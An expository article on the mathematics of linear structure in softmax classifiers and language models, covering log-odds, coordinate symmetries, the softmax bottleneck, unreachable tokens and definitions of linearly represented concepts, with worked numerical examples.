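# Linear structure in the representations of softmax classifiers and language models

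## Contexts as vectors and tokens as dual vectors

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. To do this, it turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that we can picture as a point or an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Researchers have repeatedly found that concepts such as gender, tense or the language of a text correspond to directions in these spaces. Moving a vector along one of these directions changes the concept and leaves most other things roughly the same.

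The best-known early example of linear structure comes from vectors for single words. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very close to "queen" in the word vectors of a recurrent network, an older type of language model. The network had been trained only to predict words, with no grammar built in. They then tested 8,000 grammatical analogies such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". Using their best vectors, they got the right word out of about 82,000 in 39.6% of cases. Results varied widely between verbs (62%) and adjectives (24%), and also between test sets. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a popular later set of word vectors, reached 75% on one collection of analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one.

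Concepts may line up like this because some of them, such as gender and royalty, vary more or less independently in language. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille et al., 2024) proves that certain linear patterns in a model's vectors correspond exactly to this kind of independence in the model's probabilities. Training may matter more, however. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) argues that the usual training objective and the implicit bias of gradient descent together promote linear structure. Implicit bias is the tendency of the standard training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The structure might also come from the softmax formula, the last step by which these models turn vectors into probabilities. In that case, image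 classifiers should show it too, because they end with the same step.

These answers don't exclude each other. Working out how much each contributes starts with the formula.

### The softmax formula

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 models and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. We write x for the context, meaning the text so far, and y for a candidate next token.

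A large network maps the context x to a context vector f(x) of d numbers. In current models, this is the network's state at the last position after the last layer and a final rescaling (*The Direction of Ignorance*, 2026). The output layer holds a table with a token vector g(y), also of d numbers, for each token y. In large models, d is typically a few thousand, much smaller than the number of tokens.

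To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. This dot product, f(x)·g(y), is the token's logit. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over every token y′ in the vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) calls Z by its common name, the partition function.

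With d = 2 and only four tokens one can do the whole calculation by hand. Let the context vector be (1, 2).

| Token | Token vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.26 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.70 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| D | (0, −1) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 10.61, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column.

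Z is the awkward part of the formula, since it depends on every token at once. It cancels as soon as one compares two tokens. B is about 2.7 times as probable as A, and the logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds of B against A, is exactly 1, which is the difference between their logits. In general

log [p(y|x) / p(y′|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y′))

So the choice between two tokens depends on the context only through the difference of their token vectors, which is why differences such as queen − king come up so often.

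Training adjusts the network and the table together to lower the average cross-entropy over a very large body of text. The cross-entropy of a single prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, it is 0.36 if B comes next and 4.36 if D does. The coordinates of f(x) and g(y) affect the cross-entropy only through the dot products f(x) · g(y).

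Most real models follow the formula exactly. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores et al., 2026) works with the output layers of seven language models, including Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, and six have this form. The exception is Google's Gemma 4, which limits the size of the logits with a tanh function before applying softmax, so the scores that enter the softmax are no longer plain dot products.

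In these papers, "embedding" can mean either side of the dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call f(x) an embedding and g(y) an unembedding. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) uses "context vector" for f(x) and "word embedding" for g(y).

### Token vectors as measuring rules

The context vector f(x) and the token vector g(y) both have d coordinates, but they play different roles, so picturing them as arrows in one space can be misleading. A token vector defines a linear function that takes a context vector and returns a number, the logit. Mathematicians call such a function a dual vector.

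Suppose a shopping basket holds 1 kg of apples and 2 kg of pears, which we write as the pair (1, 2). A price list with apples at 3 euros per kilo and pears at 4 is the pair (3, 4), and applying it to the basket gives a bill of 11 euros. We can add two baskets, or subtract one shop's price list from another's, but the sum of a basket and a price list has no meaning. Baskets and price lists also respond differently to a change of units. If the shop weighs apples in grams, the basket becomes (1000, 2), the price list becomes (0.003, 4), and the bill is still 11 euros. To keep the bill the same, the price must be divided by the same factor that multiplies the quantity.

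Softmax behaves in the same way. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every context vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every token vector by 10. The context (1, 2) becomes (10, 2) and token A becomes (0.1, 0), but the logit is still 1. All the other logits stay the same too, so the probabilities don't change. This is one of a large family of changes that preserve all of a model's predictions. But the angle between the context vector and token A drops from about 63 degrees to about 11, which suggests that angles between context and token vectors don't mean much by themselves.

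*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule for changing coordinates by an invertible matrix A. A displacement v between two representations becomes Av, while a linear readout w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. Both are lists of d numbers, so a researcher can add one to the other, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Converting a readout into a displacement requires additional structure, such as an inner product, and the softmax formula does not determine one.

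Calling tokens, rather than contexts, the dual vectors is a convention. The arithmetic would be identical if tokens were the vectors and contexts were the rules that act on them, but we must still keep the two sides separate.

That is harder in the many models that use a single table of vectors for both input and output, which *onóna* (2026) describes as models with tied embeddings. Each row of the table is both the vector that the network receives for a token and transforms, and the rule for scoring contexts at the output.

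The distinction also matters for the king and queen result. The network that Mikolov and colleagues trained had separate input and output tables, and they took their word vectors from the input table, so their result is not directly about g(y). Because the softmax formula contains no input table, it cannot by itself explain the pattern in those vectors. Any explanation has to involve the network between the two tables or the text.

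### The same last step in image models

An image classifier assigns probabilities to a fixed list of labels. In the standard design, described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), a deep network turns an image x into a vector h(x) of last-layer features, and a linear layer computes Wh(x) + b, one score for each class. Applying softmax to these scores gives the same formula as in a language model, with h(x) as the context vector and each row of the matrix W as a class vector, the counterpart of a token vector. If we append a 1 to every h(x) and each class's bias from b to its row of W, the score becomes a plain dot product in one more dimension. Image classifiers and language models are both trained with cross-entropy loss. The data differ, since a training image normally has one correct label, while many different tokens can follow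 the same context.

Image–text models also apply softmax to linear scores, though less obviously. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has one network for images and another for text. To decide whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, CLIP converts the photograph and each class name into vectors of length 1. It takes the dot product of the photograph's vector with each class vector, which gives their cosine similarity, then rescales the results with a temperature parameter and applies softmax. The paper notes that this is multinomial logistic regression (softmax on linear scores) with no biases. The text network generates the class vectors on demand instead of reading them from a fixed table, so adding a class requires only a new caption.

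Trager and colleagues describe image classifiers, CLIP and language models with one formula, which combines an input vector u(x) with an output vector v(y). They add that after training, it no longer matters how a model computes these vectors. Anything that follows from the formula alone must therefore hold for all three kinds of model, and a regularity found only in language models must have some other source.

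### Three meanings of "linear"

People use "linear" for at least three different claims about these models, and conflating them causes a lot of confusion.

The most modest claim is that the logits are linear in the context vector f(x). Doubling f(x) doubles every logit, and adding two context vectors adds their logits. This follows from the design of the output layer, so it holds for any model with that layer, even one with random weights, and needs no experiment to confirm it.

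The claim that concepts are directions is much stronger. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks, calls a representation linear if each feature of the input has its own direction. When several features are present, the representation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, and the paper acknowledges that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. It argues that directions are a natural format for features because most of a neural network's computation consists of linear operations. This argument has little to do with softmax and would apply at every layer, whereas f(x)·g(y) describes only the last one.

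This paper popularized the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", but the phrase is older. Lee and colleagues trace it to a 1976 cognitive science study of whether people store numerical samples along an imaginary number line, and to a 2001 study of how animals order stimuli. Using Google Scholar, they found 2 new papers with the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and never test it. Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

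Another claim is that a linear probe, a linear function that a researcher fits to a model's vectors, can read off a property. This can be true even when the differences between paired words don't share a direction, as the four token vectors of the worked example show. Suppose king is (1, 0), queen (0, 1), woman (−1, 0) and man (0, −1). Then queen − king and woman − man are both (−1, 1), so gender is a direction. If the same four vectors are instead assigned so that king is (1, 0), queen (−1, 0), man (0, 1) and woman (0, −1), the differences are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which are at right angles. A context vector such as (−1, 1) then favours queen over king but man over woman. A linear probe can still separate the male words from the female ones, because the two coordinates add up to 1 for both male words and to −1 for both female words.

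The logits are linear under either arrangement, so the formula by itself does not choose between them.

A probe can also succeed by relying on a property that is merely correlated with the one it is meant to detect. Park and colleagues give the example of a model whose French text is disproportionately about men. A probe for gender could pick up on the language, while the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" would not carry that correlation. Even a probe that has found the right property shows only that the vector contains the information, and Lee and colleagues stress that the model may not use it to produce its output. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the representation. In steering, for instance, they add a vector to it and check whether the output switches from English to French while its other properties stay the same.

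## What the softmax formula forces on every classifier

Every model that applies softmax to dot products obeys a few exact rules, whatever its outputs are and wherever its weights come from. They all follow from the log-odds identity derived earlier:

log [p(y|x) / p(y′|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y′))

### What happens when a context vector moves

Adding a vector v to a context vector changes the log-odds of y against y′ by v·(g(y) − g(y′)), whatever the context. The four tokens in the earlier example had the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). Adding (1, 0) to any context vector raises the log-odds of A against C by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and does not change the odds of B against D.

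This is the simplest form of steering, and at the last layer it always works this regularly. But the formula doesn't provide a meaningful v. A vector that moves probability from "he" to "she" may also change the relative probabilities of thousands of unrelated word pairs.

Adding two context vectors gives each token a probability proportional to the product of its probabilities under the two vectors, because exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b).

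| Context vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| (1, −2) | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| (2, 0), their sum | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A is not the most likely option in either context, but it is by far the most likely under the sum of the two context vectors, because it has a fair probability in both contexts, while D is very unlikely in one and B is very unlikely in the other. By the same reasoning, multiplying a context vector by a positive number t raises every probability to the power t, and softmax then rescales the results to add up to 1.

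These rules describe only the output layer, so the sum of two context vectors may not be the vector of any actual text.

### Changes of coordinates that leave every prediction alone

The change of coordinates by an invertible matrix A, described earlier, preserves all the logits. The probabilities allow a little more freedom, because we can also add one fixed vector c to every token vector:

f(x) → A f(x), g(y) → A⁻ᵀ g(y) + c

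The new logit is f(x)·g(y) + (A f(x))·c. The extra term depends on the context but is the same for every token, so it cancels when softmax divides by Z. For example, adding (5, 5) to all four token vectors raises every logit in the context (1, 2) by 15 and leaves every probability unchanged.

So the position of a token vector has no meaning by itself, and the cosine between two token vectors depends on the arbitrary choices of c and A. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, remove the dependence on c by choosing one token as a pivot and subtracting its vector from all the others.

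Context vectors are different, because they have a natural origin. The zero vector gives every token a logit of 0 and hence the uniform distribution, with probability 1/V for each of V tokens. No choice of A and c moves that point. If we added the same vector to every context vector, the probabilities would generally change. (Whether two models with equal predictions must always be related by some A and c is a harder question, which needs extra assumptions.)

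Some dimensions of the vectors may not affect the probabilities. Marconato and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which the context vectors use only the first two coordinates, and the token vectors differ only in the first and third. Only the first coordinate then affects the probabilities. They define the model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions that affect the probabilities, which can be smaller than d.

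Two common design choices change these results. One is an output bias b(y), like the one in the standard image classifier. The log-odds then include the constant b(y) − b(y′), and the zero vector gives softmax(b) instead of the uniform distribution. The origin of the context vectors also becomes arbitrary, since we can add any vector s to all of them and subtract s·g(y) from each bias without changing a prediction. The product of two distributions counts the bias twice, so the multiplication rule must also divide by softmax(b).

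The other is the rescaling that most language models apply just before the output layer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that this normalisation puts the context vectors on the surface of a sphere, which the output layer then stretches and rotates into an ellipse in the space of logits. The paper proposes using the ellipse as a signature of the model.

The sum of two points on a sphere is usually not on the sphere, so ordinary text will not produce it. If the normalisation adds no offset, ordinary text cannot produce the zero vector either, because it lies at the sphere's centre. A researcher can still add vectors after the normalisation, and the rules above then hold exactly. Adding a vector before the normalisation has a less predictable effect, because the model rescales the result.

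### The rank of the log-odds

We can arrange the log-odds of every token against a pivot token in a table with one row per context and one column per token. By the identity, this table is the product of a matrix of context vectors, which has d columns, and a matrix of token differences, which has d rows. The table therefore has rank at most d, so we can choose at most d of its columns and compute all the others as weighted sums of them, using the same weights in every row.

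In the four-token example d is 2, so with D as the pivot one of the three remaining columns must be redundant. The differences are A − D = (1, 1), B − D = (0, 2) and C − D = (−1, 1), and the last is the second minus the first. It follows that

p(A)·p(C) = p(B)·p(D)

in every context. In the context (1, 2), for instance, both products are about 0.009. If the four tokens are king, queen, woman and man, in that order, the odds of king against queen must equal the odds of man against woman, whatever the text says. The only way to break the relation is to change the token vectors.

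The rank bound guarantees relations like this whenever V − 1 is larger than d. It doesn't guarantee that they involve four related words, or that the weights are as simple as 1 and −1. A model with random token vectors satisfies just as many relations, but each is a meaningless combination of up to d + 1 columns. So the parallel differences found in trained models are a special case of these relations, and the bound doesn't explain why they occur.

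Log-probabilities can span at most d + 1 dimensions, compared with d for logits. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) show in *Sigsoftmax* that taking the logarithm of softmax subtracts the same number, log Z(x), from every logit in a row, which adds at most one dimension. They note that an output bias can also add one dimension to the logits.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that uses this bound to recover a commercial model's output dimension d through its public interface. In the simplest version, the interface returns the logits of all tokens. The attacker sends many prompts and stacks the resulting logit vectors into a matrix. Each vector may contain tens of thousands of numbers, but the rank of the matrix stops growing once it reaches d, assuming that the output layer uses all its dimensions. In practice, rounding errors obscure the exact rank,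 so the attacker counts the singular values (the sizes of the matrix's independent components) that are clearly above the noise.

The paper then recovers the output matrix, but because of the symmetry above, the outputs alone can determine it only up to an unknown A. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) looks for a similar low rank in the logits of longer sequences, where the output layer no longer guarantees it.

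### Why the constraint disappears when d is large

With d = V − 1, the softmax form can represent any table of probabilities over V tokens, for any number of contexts, as long as no entry is zero. To construct it, we choose a pivot token and let f(x) be the list of the other tokens' log-odds against it. We give the pivot the zero vector, and give every other token a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere.

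Suppose there are three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is the pivot. The context vector is then (log 2.5, log 1.5), or about (0.92, 0.41), and the token vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The exponentials of the logits are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Dividing them by their sum, 5, gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

If we filled the table with random numbers, the log-odds would still be linear in f(x), and adding context vectors would still multiply distributions. If there are only n contexts, d = n is also enough to represent the table, since each context can have its own coordinate.

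Marconato and colleagues mention a related result that, for real-valued inputs, models of this form can approximate any conditional distribution as closely as desired if d is large enough. They expect that something similar may hold for next-token predictors.

The softmax formula constrains a model's probabilities only when d is small compared with the number of outputs. An image classifier with 10 classes and 512 features has far more dimensions than it needs, so the rank bound doesn't limit its probabilities. A language model may have 200,000 tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so the bound excludes most tables of probabilities.

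### The softmax bottleneck

Researchers first treated this limit as a defect. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* showed that if the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank above d + 1, a softmax model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however powerful the network before the output layer. The paper suggested that this matrix probably has a very high rank for natural language, because the meaning of a text can vary in so many ways.

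Kanai and colleagues traced the problem to the exponential in softmax. The logarithm undoes it, so log-probabilities remain a linear function of the context vector apart from the shared term log Z(x). Their remedy, sigsoftmax, multiplies each exponential by a sigmoid function so that taking the logarithm no longer leaves a linear function. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (Ganea, Gelly and colleagues, 2019) instead applies a learned increasing function to each logit before softmax. The tanh in Gemma 4's output layer similarly frees the log-odds from the rank bound, though the bound still applies to the scores that enter the tanh.

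*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) notes that standard softmax is still the most popular choice despite these alternatives.

Rank is also a poor measure of how much a model loses. To match a table of log-probabilities exactly, a model has to get even the rarest tokens right, and Ganea and colleagues point out that squared errors in log-probabilities give small probabilities much more weight than large ones. They therefore worked out the lowest cross-entropy that a model with fixed token vectors can reach in a single context. It equals the highest entropy of any distribution with the same average token vector as the true distribution. A model that reaches this minimum matches the d coordinates of that average and otherwise spreads its probability as evenly as possible.

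In our four-token example, suppose that in some context A and C are each correct half the time and B and D never are. The average token vector is (0, 0). The most even distribution with that average gives each token 0.25, so this is the best the model can do. Its cross-entropy is log 4 (about 1.39), while a perfect model would reach log 2 (about 0.69). Extra dimensions would help, because each independent one adds another coordinate of the average to match. Ganea and colleagues prove that the lowest reachable cross-entropy falls as d grows, provided that the new dimensions are independent.

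The loss can also be very small. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any desired precision and for any vocabulary size. This can work if all the token vectors lie on a circle and the context vector points at the chosen token. When the context vector is very short, all tokens are about equally likely. As it gets longer, the chosen token's probability rises towards 1, passing through every value in between. The model can't control how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

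(Godey and Artzi also state that a model can match a table of positive probabilities exactly whenever its log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1. That is necessary but not sufficient. Consider two contexts with probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The log-probabilities have rank 2, but no model with d = 1 can produce both. The exact test is whether the log-odds have rank at most d.)

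*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) measured how much the bottleneck hurts real language models. It froze several trained models and fitted new output layers of limited rank to their context vectors. Performance got noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. This suggests that the bottleneck mainly affects small models, whose d may be below that level.

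Godey and Artzi argue that the more serious problem arises during training. The error signal starts with one number per vocabulary token, and the output layer compresses it to d numbers before it reaches the rest of the network. In five model families, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, they found that this step removed 95–99% of the signal's norm.

They also trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same main network but output layers of different ranks, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with about a sixteenth as much training text. But a low rank also limits which distributions the model can express, so this comparison doesn't show which effect was responsible.

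To separate them, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent it. A model with d = 576 learned to repeat the symbol when the language had 16,384 symbols, but with 131,072 it failed to converge properly at any learning rate they tried. This is good evidence that limited expressiveness isn't the only problem. But the amount of training text was fixed, so each symbol appeared only about 300 times in the larger language, compared with about 2,500 in the smaller one, and this rarity may explain part of the failure.

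### Tokens that can never come first

If we add a fifth token, E, to the example at (0, 0), the center of the square formed by the other four, its logit is always 0. The logits of A and C are always opposite, so one of them is at least 0, and E's logit can never be higher than both. The highest probability E can reach is 0.2, when all five tokens are tied.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the general version in *Stolen Probability*. The convex hull of the token vectors is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A token whose vector lies strictly inside it is a weighted average of the tokens at the corners, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can't exceed the largest. In their example, if the vector for "America" lay inside the hull, the model could never give "America" a high probability, even after "the United States of".

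They looked for such tokens in small recurrent language models. In one type of model, they counted 6,155 interior words at d = 50 and 2,064 at d = 200. At d = 50, the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities on the training text had an average maximum probability of only 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for the corresponding 500 words outside the interior set. The counts are approximate because finding the exact hull was too slow above ten dimensions. They used a shortcut instead, which they could check only in spaces small enough for an exact calculation.

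Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test for unreachable tokens. For each token, they ran a quick search for a context vector that ranks it first. If that failed, they used linear programming to find one or prove that none exists. They found no unreachable tokens in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Thirteen of 143 translation models had some, all from one collection with d = 512. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or encoding artifacts, and Grivas and colleagues did not expect them to affect translation quality.

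A softmax model can have unreachable tokens but doesn't have to, even when d is 2, because tokens placed on a circle are all corners of the hull. The same reasoning applies to CLIP, which scales every class vector to length 1. If no two classes share a vector, each class ranks first for some direction, although the image network may never produce that direction.

However, a small d always rules out some complete rankings. Four tokens have 24 possible orders, and Grivas and colleagues show that a model with d = 2 and no bias can produce only 12 of them when the token vectors are in general position. Our square allows just 8 because its opposite sides are parallel. For example, A − D equals B − C, so A ranks above D exactly when B ranks above C. Parallel differences therefore reduce the number of rankings the model can produce, and the softmax formula doesn't require differences to be parallel.

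### How many equally likely tokens a model can represent

In the example above, the model could not split its probability between A and C because they are opposite corners of the square. It can split its probability between A and B, which form a side. The context vector (t, t) gives both the highest logit, and as t grows their probabilities approach one half each. Whether a model can do this for every pair of corners depends on which corners of its hull share an edge.

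*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) turns this observation into an exact threshold. A softmax model can use a single set of token vectors to represent every distribution that gives k tokens a probability of 1/k each and the rest zero, if and only if d is at least 2k.

The theorem assumes that the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens and at least d + 1 tokens, and that we can choose the context vectors freely. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so "represent" here means that the probabilities approach the target as we multiply all the logits by an ever larger number.

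For that limit to be right, the context vector must give the k chosen tokens exactly the same logit and every other token a lower one. The chosen tokens must therefore form a face of the hull, as A and B do in the square. For this to work for any choice of k tokens, every set of k token vectors must form a face.

When the dimension d is at least 2k, an old construction from geometry gives token vectors for which any k tokens can share the highest logit. Each token gets its own number t and the vector (t, t², …, tᵈ). A token's logit is then a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the coordinates of the context vector. For k chosen tokens, we multiply together the factors (t − tᵢ)² and negate the product. The resulting polynomial is zero at the chosen tokens and negative at all the others. It has degree 2k, so all its coefficients except the constant term fit into the d coordinates. The constant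 term can be dropped because it would only add the same amount to every logit.

When d is smaller than 2k, Radon's theorem rules this out. It states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. Here the smaller group has at most k tokens. If a context vector gave those tokens the same logit and every other token a lower one, a point in the overlap would have two different logits, because its logit is a weighted average of the logits in each group. So the smaller group can't be a face. If it has fewer than k tokens, some set of k tokens must also fail. Otherwise we could take two sets of k that share exactly that group and add their context vectors, and the sum would give the tokens in the group the same logit and every other token a lower one.

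The threshold does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. A model with d = 4,096 has enough dimensions to represent every even split among up to 2,048 tokens, whether the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens or 200,000. Representing arbitrary probabilities requires far more dimensions, V − 1.

The result is also idealised, because in the polynomial construction the gap between the chosen tokens and their nearest rivals shrinks very quickly as k grows, so a tiny error in the context vector would make the prediction wrong. Zucchet and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows small errors in both the context vector and the resulting distribution. In that case, random token vectors are enough if d is of order k·log(V/k), which again depends mildly on the vocabulary size.

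Their experiments are consistent with this but don't test the factor of 2. They trained small language models on artificial text with known word probabilities. Increasing d improved predictions where many words could come next, but made almost no difference where only one could.

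## When a concept counts as linearly represented

The rules so far hold for any list of outputs, meaningful or not. To find out whether a model represents a concept such as gender linearly, researchers need to define "concept" and choose a test that a model could fail. Park and colleagues found three such tests in the earlier literature and worked out how they relate at the output layer.

In the subspace test for gender, queen − king should point along the same line as woman − man, and so should the difference between any other two words that differ only in gender. The measurement test requires a linear probe that can predict the concept's probability from the context vector. The intervention test requires a vector that, when added to the context vector, changes the concept without changing other concepts.

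### Concepts as lists of word pairs

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same. They treat it as a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. For simplicity, they consider only concepts with two values and put the values in order, for example from male to female. In practice, a concept is a list of word pairs such as (man, woman) and (king, queen). They also assume that the word reveals the concept's value, so "king" always means male.

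Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't be changed in both ways at once. Separable concepts can still be correlated. For example, gender and language would be correlated if French texts were mostly about men, but all four words would still exist.

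### From word pairs to a probe

On the token side, a direction w represents a concept if, for every pair on the list, the second token vector minus the first is a positive multiple of w. The multiple can vary between pairs.

A probe follows in one step. Suppose we know that the next word is either "king" or "queen". By the log-odds identity, the log-odds of "queen" are

f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) = α f(x)·w

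The positive number α depends on the pair, but w does not. So w gives the weights of a probe that predicts gender for every pair on the list.

Because the probe has no constant term, the definition requires the two words in every pair to be equally likely in the same contexts, those where f(x)·w is zero. If "actor" and "actress" are equally likely in some context, "king" and "queen" must be equally likely there too. Real words probably don't quite meet this requirement, because ordinary text favors one word over the other more strongly in some pairs than in others. A model could add a separate constant to each pair's log-odds by using a coordinate that has the same value in every context vector, but then the pairs' difference vectors would generally not be exactly parallel. Park and colleagues expect the definition to hold only approximately in practice.

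### From pairs of contexts to a steering vector

For contexts, Park and colleagues compare texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". A pair of contexts qualifies if the second makes female words more likely and, within each gender, doesn't change the odds for any separable concept. Replacing "He" with "She" may raise the odds of "queen" over "king", but it must not raise the odds of "roi" over "king". A direction v represents gender if the vectors for every qualifying pair of contexts differ by a positive multiple of v.

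To see why v works as a steering vector, let w be the token direction for gender and u the token direction for language. Moving from the first context to the second raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king", so v·w is positive. It leaves the log-odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged, so v·u is zero. Neither dot product depends on which texts we started from, so adding c times v to any context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" in proportion to c and doesn't change the log-odds of "roi" against "king".

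A two-dimensional example shows that v and w can differ. Let king be (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). The token directions are then (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language.

| Vector added to the context | Log-odds of queen against king | Log-odds of roi against king |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the token direction for gender | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1), the steering vector for gender | +1 | 0 |

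Adding the token direction makes the output more female, but also more French. (Park and colleagues convert one kind of direction into the other with a causal inner product, which they choose so that separable concepts are orthogonal.)

Lee and colleagues suggest a simpler way to connect the definitions that would work at any layer. If the same vector v is both the probe and the steering vector, adding αv raises the probe's score by α times the squared length of v. That is correct, but it only shows that the target concept changes. In the example, (1, 0) passes this test but also changes the language.

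In two dimensions, gender and language are enough to determine the steering vector up to its length. In d dimensions, the proof requires d − 1 other concepts, all separable from gender, whose token directions together with gender's span the whole space. Park and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where d is 4,096, using 27 concepts in total. With so few concepts, many different vectors satisfy all the conditions, and a vector that leaves the listed concepts unchanged may still change others.

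### Parallel differences mean proportional log-odds

A lemma in Marconato and colleagues translates the subspace test into a statement about probabilities, which we can check without looking at any vectors. Write a for g(queen) − g(king) and b for g(woman) − g(man). The lemma states that a and b are parallel, in the subspace that affects predictions, exactly when there is a number β other than zero such that in every context

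log [p(queen|x) / p(king|x)] = β · log [p(woman|x) / p(man|x)]

The restriction to a subspace is needed because a model may have dimensions that never affect its output. Here "parallel" means that a − βb is orthogonal to every context vector, so any difference between a and βb does not affect the output.

The two log-odds are f(x)·a and f(x)·b, so the left side of the equation minus the right side is f(x)·(a − βb). The equation therefore holds in every context if and only if a − βb is orthogonal to every context vector, which is what parallel means here. When the context vectors span all d dimensions, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so a must equal βb.

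With β = 1 the differences are equal, which gives the familiar queen = king − man + woman. With β = 2, "queen" is nine times as likely as "king" wherever "woman" is three times as likely as "man". Marconato and colleagues also count pairs with a negative β as parallel, but Park and colleagues do not, because contexts that favoured "queen" over "king" would then favour "man" over "woman". Marconato and colleagues exclude β = 0 because two tokens that are always equally likely would otherwise be parallel to every other pair.

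The lemma assumes exactly parallel differences, but measured differences are only roughly parallel, and a small mismatch can matter. If a − βb has length 0.1 and a context vector has length 20, the two sides of the equation can differ by up to 2, which corresponds to a factor of about 7 in the odds.

### King, queen, man and woman in three contexts

Suppose the vocabulary consists of these four words and a model gives the following probabilities.

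| Context | king | queen | man | woman | queen : king | woman : man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1 : 4 | 1 : 4 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 4 : 1 | 4 : 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4 : 1 | 2 : 3 |

In contexts A and B the two odds are equal, so judging by these two contexts alone, β is 1 and the two differences are equal. In context C the odds differ. C could be a story about a queen and her soldiers, where a royal is probably female and a commoner probably male. No single β fits all three contexts, because A and B need a β of 1 and C needs one of about −3.4.

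All three rows are valid softmax outputs, and a single model with three dimensions can produce them. Let man be (0, 0, 0), woman (1, 0, 0), king (0, 1, 0) and queen (1, 1, 1). The context vectors are then

- A: (−1.39, −0.41, 0)
- B: (1.39, −0.85, 0)
- C: (−0.41, −1.10, 1.79)

In this model, queen − king is (1, 0, 1) and woman − man is (1, 0, 0), so the differences are not parallel. The third coordinate of the context vector is nonzero in context C, so the extra 1 in queen − king affects predictions there. If A and B were the only contexts, that coordinate would always be 0, the extra 1 would never affect a prediction, and the differences would count as equal under the lemma.

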